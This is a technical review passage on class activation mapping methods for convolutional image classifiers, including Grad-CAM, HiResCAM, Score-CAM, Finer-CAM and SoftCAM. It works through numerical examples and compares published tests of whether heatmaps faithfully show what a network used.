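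Discarding negative gradients also removes evidence against the class. Suppose one channel adds 4 to a position and another subtracts 3. Their sum is 1, but a method that ignores the second channel gives 4. The sign of a gradient, like the CAM, can change even when the model's probabilities don't. The earlier change to the linear head left every probability the same but moved A's weight for channel 2 from −0.5 to 2.5, so Grad-CAM++ would ignore the channel before the change and include it afterwards.

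XGrad-CAM keeps the sign but gives more weight to gradients at active positions. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI Services* (2024) describes it as scaling the gradients by the normalised activations:

αₖ = Σₚ gₖ(p) fₖ(p) / Σ_q fₖ(q)

This weighted average equals the plain one when the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is in ResNet-50, so XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map on that network. Oh and Noh's experiments confirm this, with both methods reducing ResNet-50's confidence by 46.38 per cent on photographs of birds and by 29.53 per cent on cars. On VGG-16, where the gradient varies with position, Grad-CAM reduced confidence on cars by 56.10 per cent and XGrad-CAM by 50.59 per cent.

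LayerCAM goes further and gives each position its own weight, namely the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ max(0, gₖ(p)) fₖ(p))

Eshghi and colleagues explain that this makes it possible to collect fine detail from earlier layers, which have larger grids. They also warn that gradients can be noisy in those layers, so more detail in the map doesn't necessarily add information about the prediction.

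### HiResCAM and its guarantee

A network can also end by flattening its last feature maps into a list and applying a single linear layer to it, without any pooling. The layer then has a separate weight for each channel at each position, and the logit is

S = b + Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) fₖ(p)

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong positions in such a network. Their own method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

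H(p) = Σₖ gₖ(p) fₖ(p)

The gradient gₖ(p) equals the weight wₖ(p), so H(p) is the amount position p adds to the logit. The values of H sum to S − b, so the map is complete in the same sense as CAM is for a network with pooling.

If a single channel has activations of 2 and 2 at two positions, with weights of 3 and −1, the logit is 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 4. HiResCAM gives 6 and −2, which are the positions' actual contributions to the logit. Grad-CAM averages the weights to get 1, which gives 2 and 2, so it highlights both positions equally even though the second one lowered the logit. Grad-CAM's values also sum to 4 here, so a map can satisfy completeness and still put the evidence in the wrong place.

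The other gradient methods are easier to compare with activations of 3 and 1. With the same weights, the logit is then 9 − 1 = 8.

| Method | Weights at the two positions | Map before final clipping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 1.5 | 6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 2, 2 | 6, 2 | 8 |
| LayerCAM | 3, 0 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| HiResCAM | 3, −1 | 9, −1 | 8 |

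The first three maps become identical when each is divided by its maximum. A method with one weight per channel can scale a feature map or reverse its signs, but it cannot change the pattern within it. XGrad-CAM's map has the correct sum but still shows the second position as positive evidence. LayerCAM and HiResCAM would produce the same heatmap after clipping, but only because this example has one channel. If several channels had opposite effects at the same position, LayerCAM would show only the positive effects.

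Draelos and Carin measured such differences on photographs of 20 kinds of object from Pascal VOC 2012. Standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet have CAM's architecture, on which all three methods agree, so they built variants without pooling. For each class, they calculated the average distance between the explanation and the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was 0 because its formula defines the true contributions. Grad-CAM's distances for the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The maps therefore do differ in trained networks, but the distance has no natural scale, so it's hard to tell how different they would look to a user.

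Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap with the true outlines was 31.8 per cent for the ResNet variant and 29.4 per cent for the DenseNet variant, compared with 29.1 and 28.9 per cent for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of whether an explanation is correct, because it measures how well a map locates the object, not how faithfully it shows what the network used. They suggest that Grad-CAM tends to highlight more than the positions the network used, which happens to cover more of the object.

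They then asked crowd workers to compare the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs, without telling them which method made which map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair. The workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as the bigger one for 16 of the 20 classes, as the smoother or rounder one for all 20, and as the one focused on the named object for 18. A user choosing by appearance would therefore tend to prefer Grad-CAM's map, even though it describes these networks less accurately.

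The mistake can also make a sound model look faulty. In two examples from AxialNet, a network for chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly reject the network.

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. VGG-16 ends in three, and Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM comes with a guarantee there. The gradients describe how the logit responds to small changes around this particular image. Removing a whole region could switch units in the later layers on or off, and the logit might then change by an amount very different from the map's value. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network that ends in one fully connected layer, with or without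 pooling. Even then, the guarantee covers grid positions rather than pixels, and the map still explains a single logit, with the ambiguity that brings.

### Masking the image or removing channels

The main reason to compute weights without gradients is that a small change to a channel can affect the score differently from a large one. Suppose a later layer caps a channel's contribution, so that the logit is the smaller of the activation and 1. If the activation is 2, a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. All the gradient methods above would give the channel zero weight, although removing it would lower the logit from 1 to 0. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) lists this problem, known as saturation, among the limits of gradient methods. Another is that the channel with the largest gradient weight is not always the one that raises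 the score most. Also, some software for running finished models does not provide gradients.

Score-CAM tests each channel by masking the image. It enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by the result. The image stays visible where the channel is active and goes dark elsewhere. Score-CAM then runs the network on the masked image and records the score for the chosen class. After repeating this for every channel, it turns the scores into weights, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets any negative values in the sum to zero.

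Accounts of the method differ on which baseline score to subtract from each masked score. Pham and Oh and Noh use the score of the full image, while Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use the score of a blank one. The choice doesn't affect the weights if they come from a softmax across the channels, as in Pham's formula, because subtracting the same number from every input leaves the softmax output unchanged. With two channels and masked scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 for any baseline. Without softmax, subtracting a full-image score of 3 would give −1 and −2, and clipping would leave an empty map, whereas subtracting a blank-image score of 0 would give usable weights of 2 and 1. The drawback of softmax is that it makes every weight positive, so even a channel that counts against the class brightens the map.

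With ResNet-50, Score-CAM needs 2,048 additional forward passes per image, one for each channel. *CAPE* reports that Score-CAM took about 15 seconds for one photograph of a bird, while CAM took about 150 milliseconds on the same hardware. At those speeds, 10,000 images would take about 42 hours with Score-CAM and 25 minutes with CAM. *CAPE* attributes the long running time to computing maps for all classes, but the number of channels is a more likely explanation, because each masked pass already produces the scores for every class. Score-CAM may be fast enough for a single medical image, but not for checking a large dataset.

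Masked images also differ from the photographs that the network learned from. A masked image may show a few soft-edged patches of a bird surrounded by darkness, without the detail and consistent lighting that a photograph normally has all the way to its edges. The network was trained only on images like those in its training set, so nothing ensures that it responds sensibly to masked ones. The score may fall because the mask hid the evidence or because the image is so unusual. It may also rise for the wrong reason, for example if the bright patch has the outline of some object or the dark background resembles a night scene. Filling the hidden area with grey or a blurred copy of the image would not remove the problem. The marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues reduced it because both markers came from real X-rays.

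The same concern applies to the evidence that Score-CAM works better. In *CAPE*'s tests on ImageNet, multiplying the images by the heatmaps reduced ResNet-50's confidence by 8.5 per cent with Score-CAM and 12.6 per cent with CAM. But Score-CAM chooses its weights according to how the network responds to masked images, so it has an advantage in a test that also uses masked images. In Zhang and colleagues' deletion tests, which remove the highlighted pixels, Score-CAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on photographs of 525 bird species.

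Ablation-CAM sets one channel's feature map to zero without changing the image, then runs the rest of the network and uses the fall in the score as the channel's weight. This also requires a run for each channel, but only through the layers after the feature maps, which takes little compute if few layers remain. It avoids giving the network dark photographs, although a set of feature maps with one set to zero can also be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

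Unlike Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM does not reduce to CAM on CAM's own architecture. Removing channel k in that architecture lowers the logit by wₖFₖ, where Fₖ is the channel's mean activation. The activation therefore counts twice, once in the weight and again in the map. If two channels had the same linear-head weight but mean activations of 1 and 0.1, Ablation-CAM would give the first ten times the weight of the second. The fall in the score measures the channel's total contribution, but multiplying it by the feature map does not give the contribution of each position.

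Recipro-CAM, which Pham also describes, removes positions instead of channels. It keeps the activations at one position, sets all the others to zero and uses the resulting score as the map's value at that position. ResNet-50 has 49 positions, so this takes 49 partial runs instead of 2,048 full ones. On CAM's architecture, the score with only position p left is b + M(p)/N, so the method produces CAM's map scaled by 1/N and shifted by b.

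### Eigen-CAM and Shapley values

Eigen-CAM computes its map from the activations alone, without gradients or class scores. It finds their first principal component, the weighted combination of channels that captures the most variation between positions, and displays its value at each position. This is fast and often picks out the most prominent object. But the calculation doesn't involve a class, so the map would be the same for "husky" and "transverse flute". Replacing the linear head's weights with random numbers would change the network's predictions but not the map. Eigen-CAM therefore summarises where the feature maps vary, and cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

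Shapley values address a weakness of removing channels one at a time. Suppose two channels both detect a dog's head, and the logit is 4 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone leaves the logit at 4, so Ablation-CAM would give both a weight of zero, although together they account for the whole score. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, averages a channel's effect over every order in which the channels could be added. Whichever channel is added first raises the logit by 4 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 2. The values always sum to the difference between the score with all the channels and the score with none.

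An exact calculation would need the score for every possible subset of channels. The number of subsets doubles with each additional channel, so this is impossible for 2,048 channels. LIFT-CAM approximates the values with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. ShapleyCAM instead uses first and second derivatives of the score. Both avoid a separate run for each channel, but the result depends on how accurate the approximation is.

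In a network with one linear layer after pooling, the channels do not interact, so the Shapley value of a channel, measured against a baseline of zero, is wₖFₖ. This is the same as the fall in score that Ablation-CAM measures. Shapley values therefore leave little room for improvement, and *CAPE* found almost no difference between LIFT-CAM and CAM for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with confidence falling by 12.7 and 12.6 per cent respectively. Shapley values can help more when several non-linear layers follow the feature maps. Even then, dividing the score fairly among channels does not determine how to divide each channel's share among positions.

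### Comparing a class with a similar one

Zhang and colleagues argue that CAM-family methods do poorly on similar classes because they explain the wrong score, a problem that better weights don't fix. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for both species because the body raises both logits, even though it doesn't help to distinguish them.

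Finer-CAM explains a difference between logits. For a class c and a similar class d, it replaces the logit of c with

S_c − γ S_d

where γ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the channel weights become

αₖ = αₖ(c) − γ αₖ(d)

Finer-CAM then forms the weighted sum and sets negative values to zero. If γ is 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and larger values concentrate the map on details that distinguish the classes. The comparison uses the network's weights for the other species, so it needs no photograph of that species. By default, Finer-CAM sets γ to 0.6 and averages the weights over the three most similar classes. The same change works with Score-CAM, which then measures how each masked image affects both classes' scores.

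On CAM's architecture with γ = 1, this is the difference map described earlier, apart from the factor 1/N and the clipping. Only γ = 1 removes the ambiguity completely. In the two-by-two example with γ = 0.6, B's map minus 0.6 times A's map is −2.4, 0 / 2.6, 2.6. It becomes −2.4, 0 / 5, 5 after the weight change that left all the probabilities the same. With γ = 1, the map is −4, 0 / 3, 3 in both cases. The default γ is therefore a compromise between showing the whole object and showing only what distinguishes it.

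Finer-CAM subtracts the weights first and clips negative values once, at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps instead gave noisy results, because clipping had already removed the negative values from each map.

The researchers tested the method mainly on image features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, with a linear classifier on top. They hid the highest-ranked 5 per cent of pixels in each map and measured how much more the predicted class's probability fell than the most similar class's. A larger relative drop means the hidden pixels did more to separate the two classes. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM before and after the change.

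| Images | Relative drop (higher is better) | Deletion test (lower is better) | Share of the heatmap inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 bird species | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.079 → 0.076 | not measured |
| 200 bird species | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| 196 car models | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.561 → 0.565 |

Finer-CAM improves the relative drop by about a tenth, and does so fairly consistently, although Score-CAM did slightly worse with the change in one test on features from another model. Results on the deletion test, which tracks only the probability of the predicted class, barely changed. Zhang and colleagues reply that this test is the wrong measure for a method that compares classes. Their reply is reasonable, but the relative drop closely matches what Finer-CAM is designed to maximise. In a test on the 525 species, comparing with the second most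 likely class alone gave a relative drop of 0.198, compared with 0.192 for three classes together. The researchers acknowledge that using the second class alone optimises the measure directly. Comparing with the fourth most likely class gave 0.174, no better than ordinary Grad-CAM.

The choice of comparison also changes the explanation. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar species the siskin was compared with. All three Finer-CAM maps can be correct, because each shows what distinguishes the siskin from a different species, but a user has to know which species the software used.

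Finer-CAM can fail when the classifier is wrong or when classes with similar logits do not look alike. Wrong predictions were common in some of these experiments. The classifier built on CLIP, for example, correctly identified only 58.4 per cent of the images of the 200 bird species. When an image is misclassified, comparing the predicted species with the true one would at least show which regions favoured the wrong species.

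## Tests of whether heatmaps show what the model used

CAM-family methods often produce different maps for the same image and class, and nobody knows in advance which regions a trained network relies on, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Eshghi and colleagues describe this work as fragmented because papers follow different protocols. Maps that explain nothing can also score well on some of the tests.

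### Randomising the network or its labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps change when the network changes. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

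Grad-CAM and plain gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation's maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

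Whether a method passes depends partly on how one measures change in its maps. In maps from Integrated Gradients, another pixel-level method, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original ones. Even Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut, because its scores for an ImageNet classifier on structural similarity, a measure of visual resemblance, clustered with those of the two methods that failed.

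The test results also depend on the choice of images. When a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it, so maps from very different networks can look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test with two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, where one network learns to name the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

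Passing this test is a weak requirement because a method can respond to the weights and still use them wrongly. Suppose a faulty program computed a CAM but applied each channel's weight to the next channel. Random weights would change its maps as much as they change correct ones, so the program would pass even though nearly every value in its maps would be wrong. The test is better at ruling methods out. Eigen-CAM, for example, would fail at the first step because it never uses the linear head. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as checks to run before using a method, rather than as a verdict on existing ones.

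### Removing or keeping the highlighted pixels

The most common tests alter the image and measure how the network's confidence responds. To compute the average drop, researchers multiply each image by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright. If the class has probability y for the full image and o for the masked one, the drop for that image is

100 × max(0, y − o) / y

and the score is the mean over all images. Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which o is higher than y. Suppose the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The drops are 25 and 0 per cent, so the average drop is 12.5 per cent and the increase in confidence is 50 per cent. A good map should have a low average drop and a high increase in confidence. Pham traces both measures to the paper that introduced Grad-CAM++.

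In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels from the most to the least highlighted and plot the model's probability for the class as it falls. In an insertion test, they start with a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) exposed a weakness in the first two measures with a map called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner. The table gives the paper's results, in per cent, for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

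| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Mean brightness of the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 22.2 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8 | 40.6 | 44.0 | 14.1 | 53.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 54.2 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

Fake-CAM is the same for every image, yet it has the best average drop and increase in confidence because it hides almost nothing. Maps from Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM are about twice as bright as those from Grad-CAM, so they hide less of the image, which probably explains part of their advantage on these measures. The two methods also do better on deletion and insertion, which depend only on the order of the pixels, so brightness cannot be the whole explanation.

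Clipping negative values may also affect the scores. CAM and Grad-CAM should score the same on ResNet-50, but CAM's average drop in *CAPE* was 12.6 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent for Grad-CAM here. The two papers do almost agree on Score-CAM. The gap between CAM and Grad-CAM may be because the CAM maps in *CAPE* kept their negative values before rescaling, which would leave more of each image visible.

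Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, that penalises bright maps. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the average drop, one minus the brightness, and coherency, which measures how well the map matches a new map computed from the masked image. Fake-CAM scores almost zero. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) then showed in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that an uninformative map can still score well. Their map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. If dimming the image by half did not lower the network's confidence, this map's ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 75 per cent, close to Grad-CAM's 75.3 per cent on ResNet-50.

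A harder problem is that the altered images, like Score-CAM's masked ones, do not resemble the training images. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether performance falls only because evidence is missing.

One remedy, known as remove-and-retrain or ROAR, is to remove the highlighted pixels from every training and test image and train a new network on the altered images. A sharp fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the new network could not find elsewhere. However, the test does not show what the original network used. Suppose a network recognised pneumonia only from a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. A perfect map would highlight the marker, but a new network trained without the marker could learn to use the lungs instead. Accuracy might hardly fall, so the perfect map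 would score poorly.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on masks alone, which showed the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image that a map had marked for removal. Its accuracy was almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

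The ROAD (remove and debias) test makes the removed area hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting each direct neighbour at 1/6 and each diagonal one at 1/12, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for their values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first, to check whether the two rankings agreed. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, there was almost no agreement: the rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without it. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

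The eight methods were all variants of two pixel-gradient methods. Agreement between the two orders also does not prove that the ranking is correct. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a map improved its ROAD result in most comparisons, although blurring adds no information about the network. ROAD may therefore favour CAM-family methods over pixel-level ones, because enlarging a coarse grid already produces a smooth map. ROAD also uses only the ranking of the pixels, so a map with one strong peak gets the same score as a nearly flat map that ranks them identically.

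### Tests with a known answer

Researchers who build the images or the network themselves can know in advance part of what the model uses. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class, and the networks were about 99 per cent accurate. They compared heatmaps from ten methods with the true outlines of the shapes and examined how well each score for evaluating heatmaps tracked the agreement. Average drop tracked it worst, and ROAD did better. Their own score, which replaces average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, tracked it best.

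However, a network could recognise a triangle by a single corner, so a faithful map might agree poorly with the full outline. The CAM-family maps also came from an early stage of each network rather than the last convolutional layer, where people normally compute them.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, instead built a network that could not use part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last grid had 14 by 14 positions. The next layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position, and they fixed the weights for the lower nine rows at zero throughout training. Pixels low in the image can still affect the upper five rows, so the researchers traced those rows' receptive fields and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, had no influence. The network still classified 66.5 per cent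 of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a seam, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to create pictures of one animal stacked on another.

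Each heatmap's score was the square root of the sum of its squared values in the unseen rows, divided by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. A faithful map should score 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score the square root of 54/224, or about 49 per cent.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
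| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the second animal to some extent. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 per cent. Because the score uses squares, this means that only about 5 per cent of the heatmap's squared values were in the unseen rows, so most of the highlighting was in the part that the network could see. Opti-CAM, which searches for channel weights that keep the class score high when the heatmap masks the image, did worse than Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map would have.

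This happens because these methods give each channel a single weight, which they apply in the lower nine rows too. HiResCAM uses the gradient at each position, which is zero in those rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but its formula would also give zero wherever the gradient is zero.

HiResCAM scored perfectly and correctly identified which grid positions counted, but its heatmap was wrong about the pixels. The heatmap was empty over the lower 61 per cent of the image, although the network could use much of that area through the receptive fields of the upper rows.

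Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for Grad-CAM on a simpler network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. All the other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the network has V filters, n grid positions before pooling and n′ after it, the expected Grad-CAM value at position p satisfies

E[L(p)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(n′/(16π)) · (τ²/n) · ‖m‖

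where ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under p. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

The bound is positive because clipping removes the negative values. Before clipping, the expected value is zero, because the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in Grad-CAM keeps the ignored half empty, but it applies to an untrained network and does not predict how bright that half will be after training. The experiment measures that brightness for one trained network.

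The masked network is also an extreme case. This error cannot arise in ResNet-50, which applies the same linear-head weights at every position. An ordinary VGG-16 weights positions separately, but it is unlikely to ignore a whole region, so its errors would probably be smaller and harder to notice.

### Whether a grid position depends on the region beneath it

A map can have the right value at every grid position and still mislead when software lays it over the image. This overlay relies on the assumption that each position in a deep feature map depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this assumption in *FAME*. They chose one position in a 7 by 7 grid and altered the image over 500 steps to push all the activations there towards zero. At each step, they computed the gradient of those activations with respect to the pixels and changed the pixels slightly in the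 direction that reduced the activations. The pixels that changed most overall were those with the greatest influence on that position. If the assumption were correct, these pixels would all lie beneath it.

In a photograph of a bear, some grid positions in ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. Three face-recognition networks of different depths also differed. In the shallowest, positions in the top row of the grid depended on fairly local areas. In the two deeper ones, they depended on the centre of the face, well below the region that a heatmap would colour.

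The evidence for this is a set of example images without a summary figure, so it does not show how often or how far the influence shifts. The test also finds the pixels that most easily suppress an activation, which may not be the ones that produced it. But the wide areas fit the receptive-field measurements by Luo and colleagues. The shift towards the centre means that a heatmap can be displaced as well as blurred. Part of this shift may arise because the receptive field of a position at the edge of the grid extends beyond the image, where there is no image content.

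Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-based methods are unreliable. This seems too strong for the grid values, because a CAM divides the logit exactly among the positions, regardless of which pixels influenced each one. The conclusion fits the enlarged heatmap better, and later designs address the problem by keeping receptive fields small.

The researchers' own method alters the pixels to lower the class's logit, without using the grid. They compared it with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a ROAD score that is higher when performance falls faster. With the top 10 per cent of pixels removed, their method scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. With 50 per cent removed, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 2.26 to 2.17. Pixel-level maps may therefore be better at identifying the few most important pixels, but a method that works by changing pixels has some advantage in a test that also changes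 pixels.

### What one explanation can reveal about a network

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can conclude with certainty from an explanation of a single prediction. They start with all the functions the user considers possible. The prediction rules out every function that gives a different output for this input, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other data. More precisely, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before.

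For example, suppose a function of one variable has the value 3 and the slope 2 at x = 0. If the user knows that the function is a straight line, they can conclude that its value at x = 1 is 5. But if the function may have tiny ripples, it could be 3 + 0.01 sin(200x), which has the same value and slope at 0 but stays within 0.01 of 3 everywhere. The user then can't infer the value at x = 1 from the slope at 0.

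Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its steepness is limited. For any finite sample, one can change the function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to produce a given gradient without affecting the predictions on the sample. Any finite number of gradient explanations is uninformative for the same reason. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they can change between inputs.

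The theorem covers tabular data whose probability density is positive throughout a bounded region. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The researchers leave images to future work and do not analyse CAM. Their standard is also strict, since an explanation is still uninformative if it makes some functions much less likely without excluding them. They accept that such explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

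In CAM's own architecture, the step from the grid to the logit is linear, but the step from pixels to features is more complicated. A map that highlights a dog's head doesn't guarantee that covering the head in the photograph would lower the score by a matching amount, or that the network will use the head in the next photograph. Checking this requires running the network on the altered image or on more photographs.

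Günther and colleagues also show that a gradient becomes informative if the user knows that it is stable near the input. Heatmaps are not normally guaranteed to be stable, since imperceptible changes to an image can alter its map while the prediction stays the same. Certified robustness can provide a limited guarantee. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far the pixels of a traffic-sign image can change before the set of highest-ranked positions in its CAM might change, but the method works well only for small networks.

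## Making the class map the classifier's last layer

Post-hoc maps need so much testing because the classifier never uses them. Djoumessi and Berens (2025) try to avoid this problem in *Soft-CAM* by making the map a layer of the classifier, so that the network computes its prediction from the map. They present the method, SoftCAM, as a way to make any black-box convolutional network inherently interpretable for uses such as medicine.

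SoftCAM keeps a network's convolutional layers and replaces everything after them. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the last grid of ResNet-50 has 16 by 16 positions and 2,048 channels. SoftCAM removes the global average pooling and the linear head, and adds a convolutional layer with one filter per class. Each filter is one position wide and spans all the channels. It turns the 2,048 values at position p into a single number:

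A(p) = b + Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The 256 numbers for a class are its class-evidence map. The network averages each map to get the logit for that class,

S = (1/N) Σₚ A(p)

and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Earlier medical classifiers with a similar layer

*Transferability of Deep Learning Algorithms for Malignancy Detection in Confocal Laser Endomicroscopy* (Aubreville, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019) describes a related design for detecting cancer in microscope images of living tissue from the mouth and vocal cords. The network pooled its features and classified the image in the usual way. After training it, the researchers added a second branch that applied the last layer's weights at each position in a 17 by 17 grid, then took a softmax there.

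The second branch shares its weights with the classifier, but the prediction is not computed from the map. The map's average can also differ from the predicted probability, because the map applies the softmax at each position. Suppose the logit for cancer is 6 higher than the logit for healthy tissue at one position and 2 lower at another. The average difference is 2, so the predicted probability of cancer is 0.88. The map would show probabilities of 1.00 and 0.12, which average 0.56. Aubreville and colleagues noticed something similar in an example where the map showed elevated cancer probabilities in low-contrast areas, but these did not affect the result for the image. SoftCAM avoids this mismatch by averaging before the softmax.

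Ye, Xia and Yang (2021), in *Explainable AI for COVID-19 CT Classifiers*, came closer to SoftCAM by replacing the linear head with one-position-wide filters before training, so the map layer trained with the rest of the network. Their model correctly classified 89.2 per cent of the chest scans in a public collection, compared with 53.7 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on single slices. They describe the two kinds of head as mathematically equivalent, so the map layer cannot account for the gain, which they attribute to the way their model combined the slices of a scan.

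### In ResNet-50, the new head computes what the old one did

A(p) equals the CAM, M(p), plus a constant b. The average of A(p) is therefore the mean of M plus b, which is the original ResNet-50's logit.

The two versions are also equivalent during training. They have the same weights and loss, so they have the same gradients. If they started from identical weights and were trained on the same images in the same order, they would stay identical apart from rounding errors. SoftCAM therefore can't change the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without a further modification.

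Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, confirmed this by copying the weights of trained ResNet-50 networks into the new head without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 0.899 on photographs of the retina and 0.953 on chest X-rays, and they describe the resulting maps as identical to CAM. They also call post-hoc maps inherently unfaithful, arguing that such maps do not drive the output. For this network, the two statements are hard to reconcile, because computing the same numbers just before the prediction instead of after it cannot make them faithful. If the converted network is interpretable in this limited sense, the original ResNet-50 already was too.

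Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that any classifier with average pooling and a linear head already averages local logits, so a user can read them from an unmodified network. Karjauv checked which class had the highest logit at each position in ImageNet classifiers. For 94.3 per cent of the images, ResNet-50 predicted the correct class at one or more positions inside the object's box. This measure is lenient because one correct position is enough. ResNet-50 was correct at only 33.7 per cent of the positions inside the boxes.

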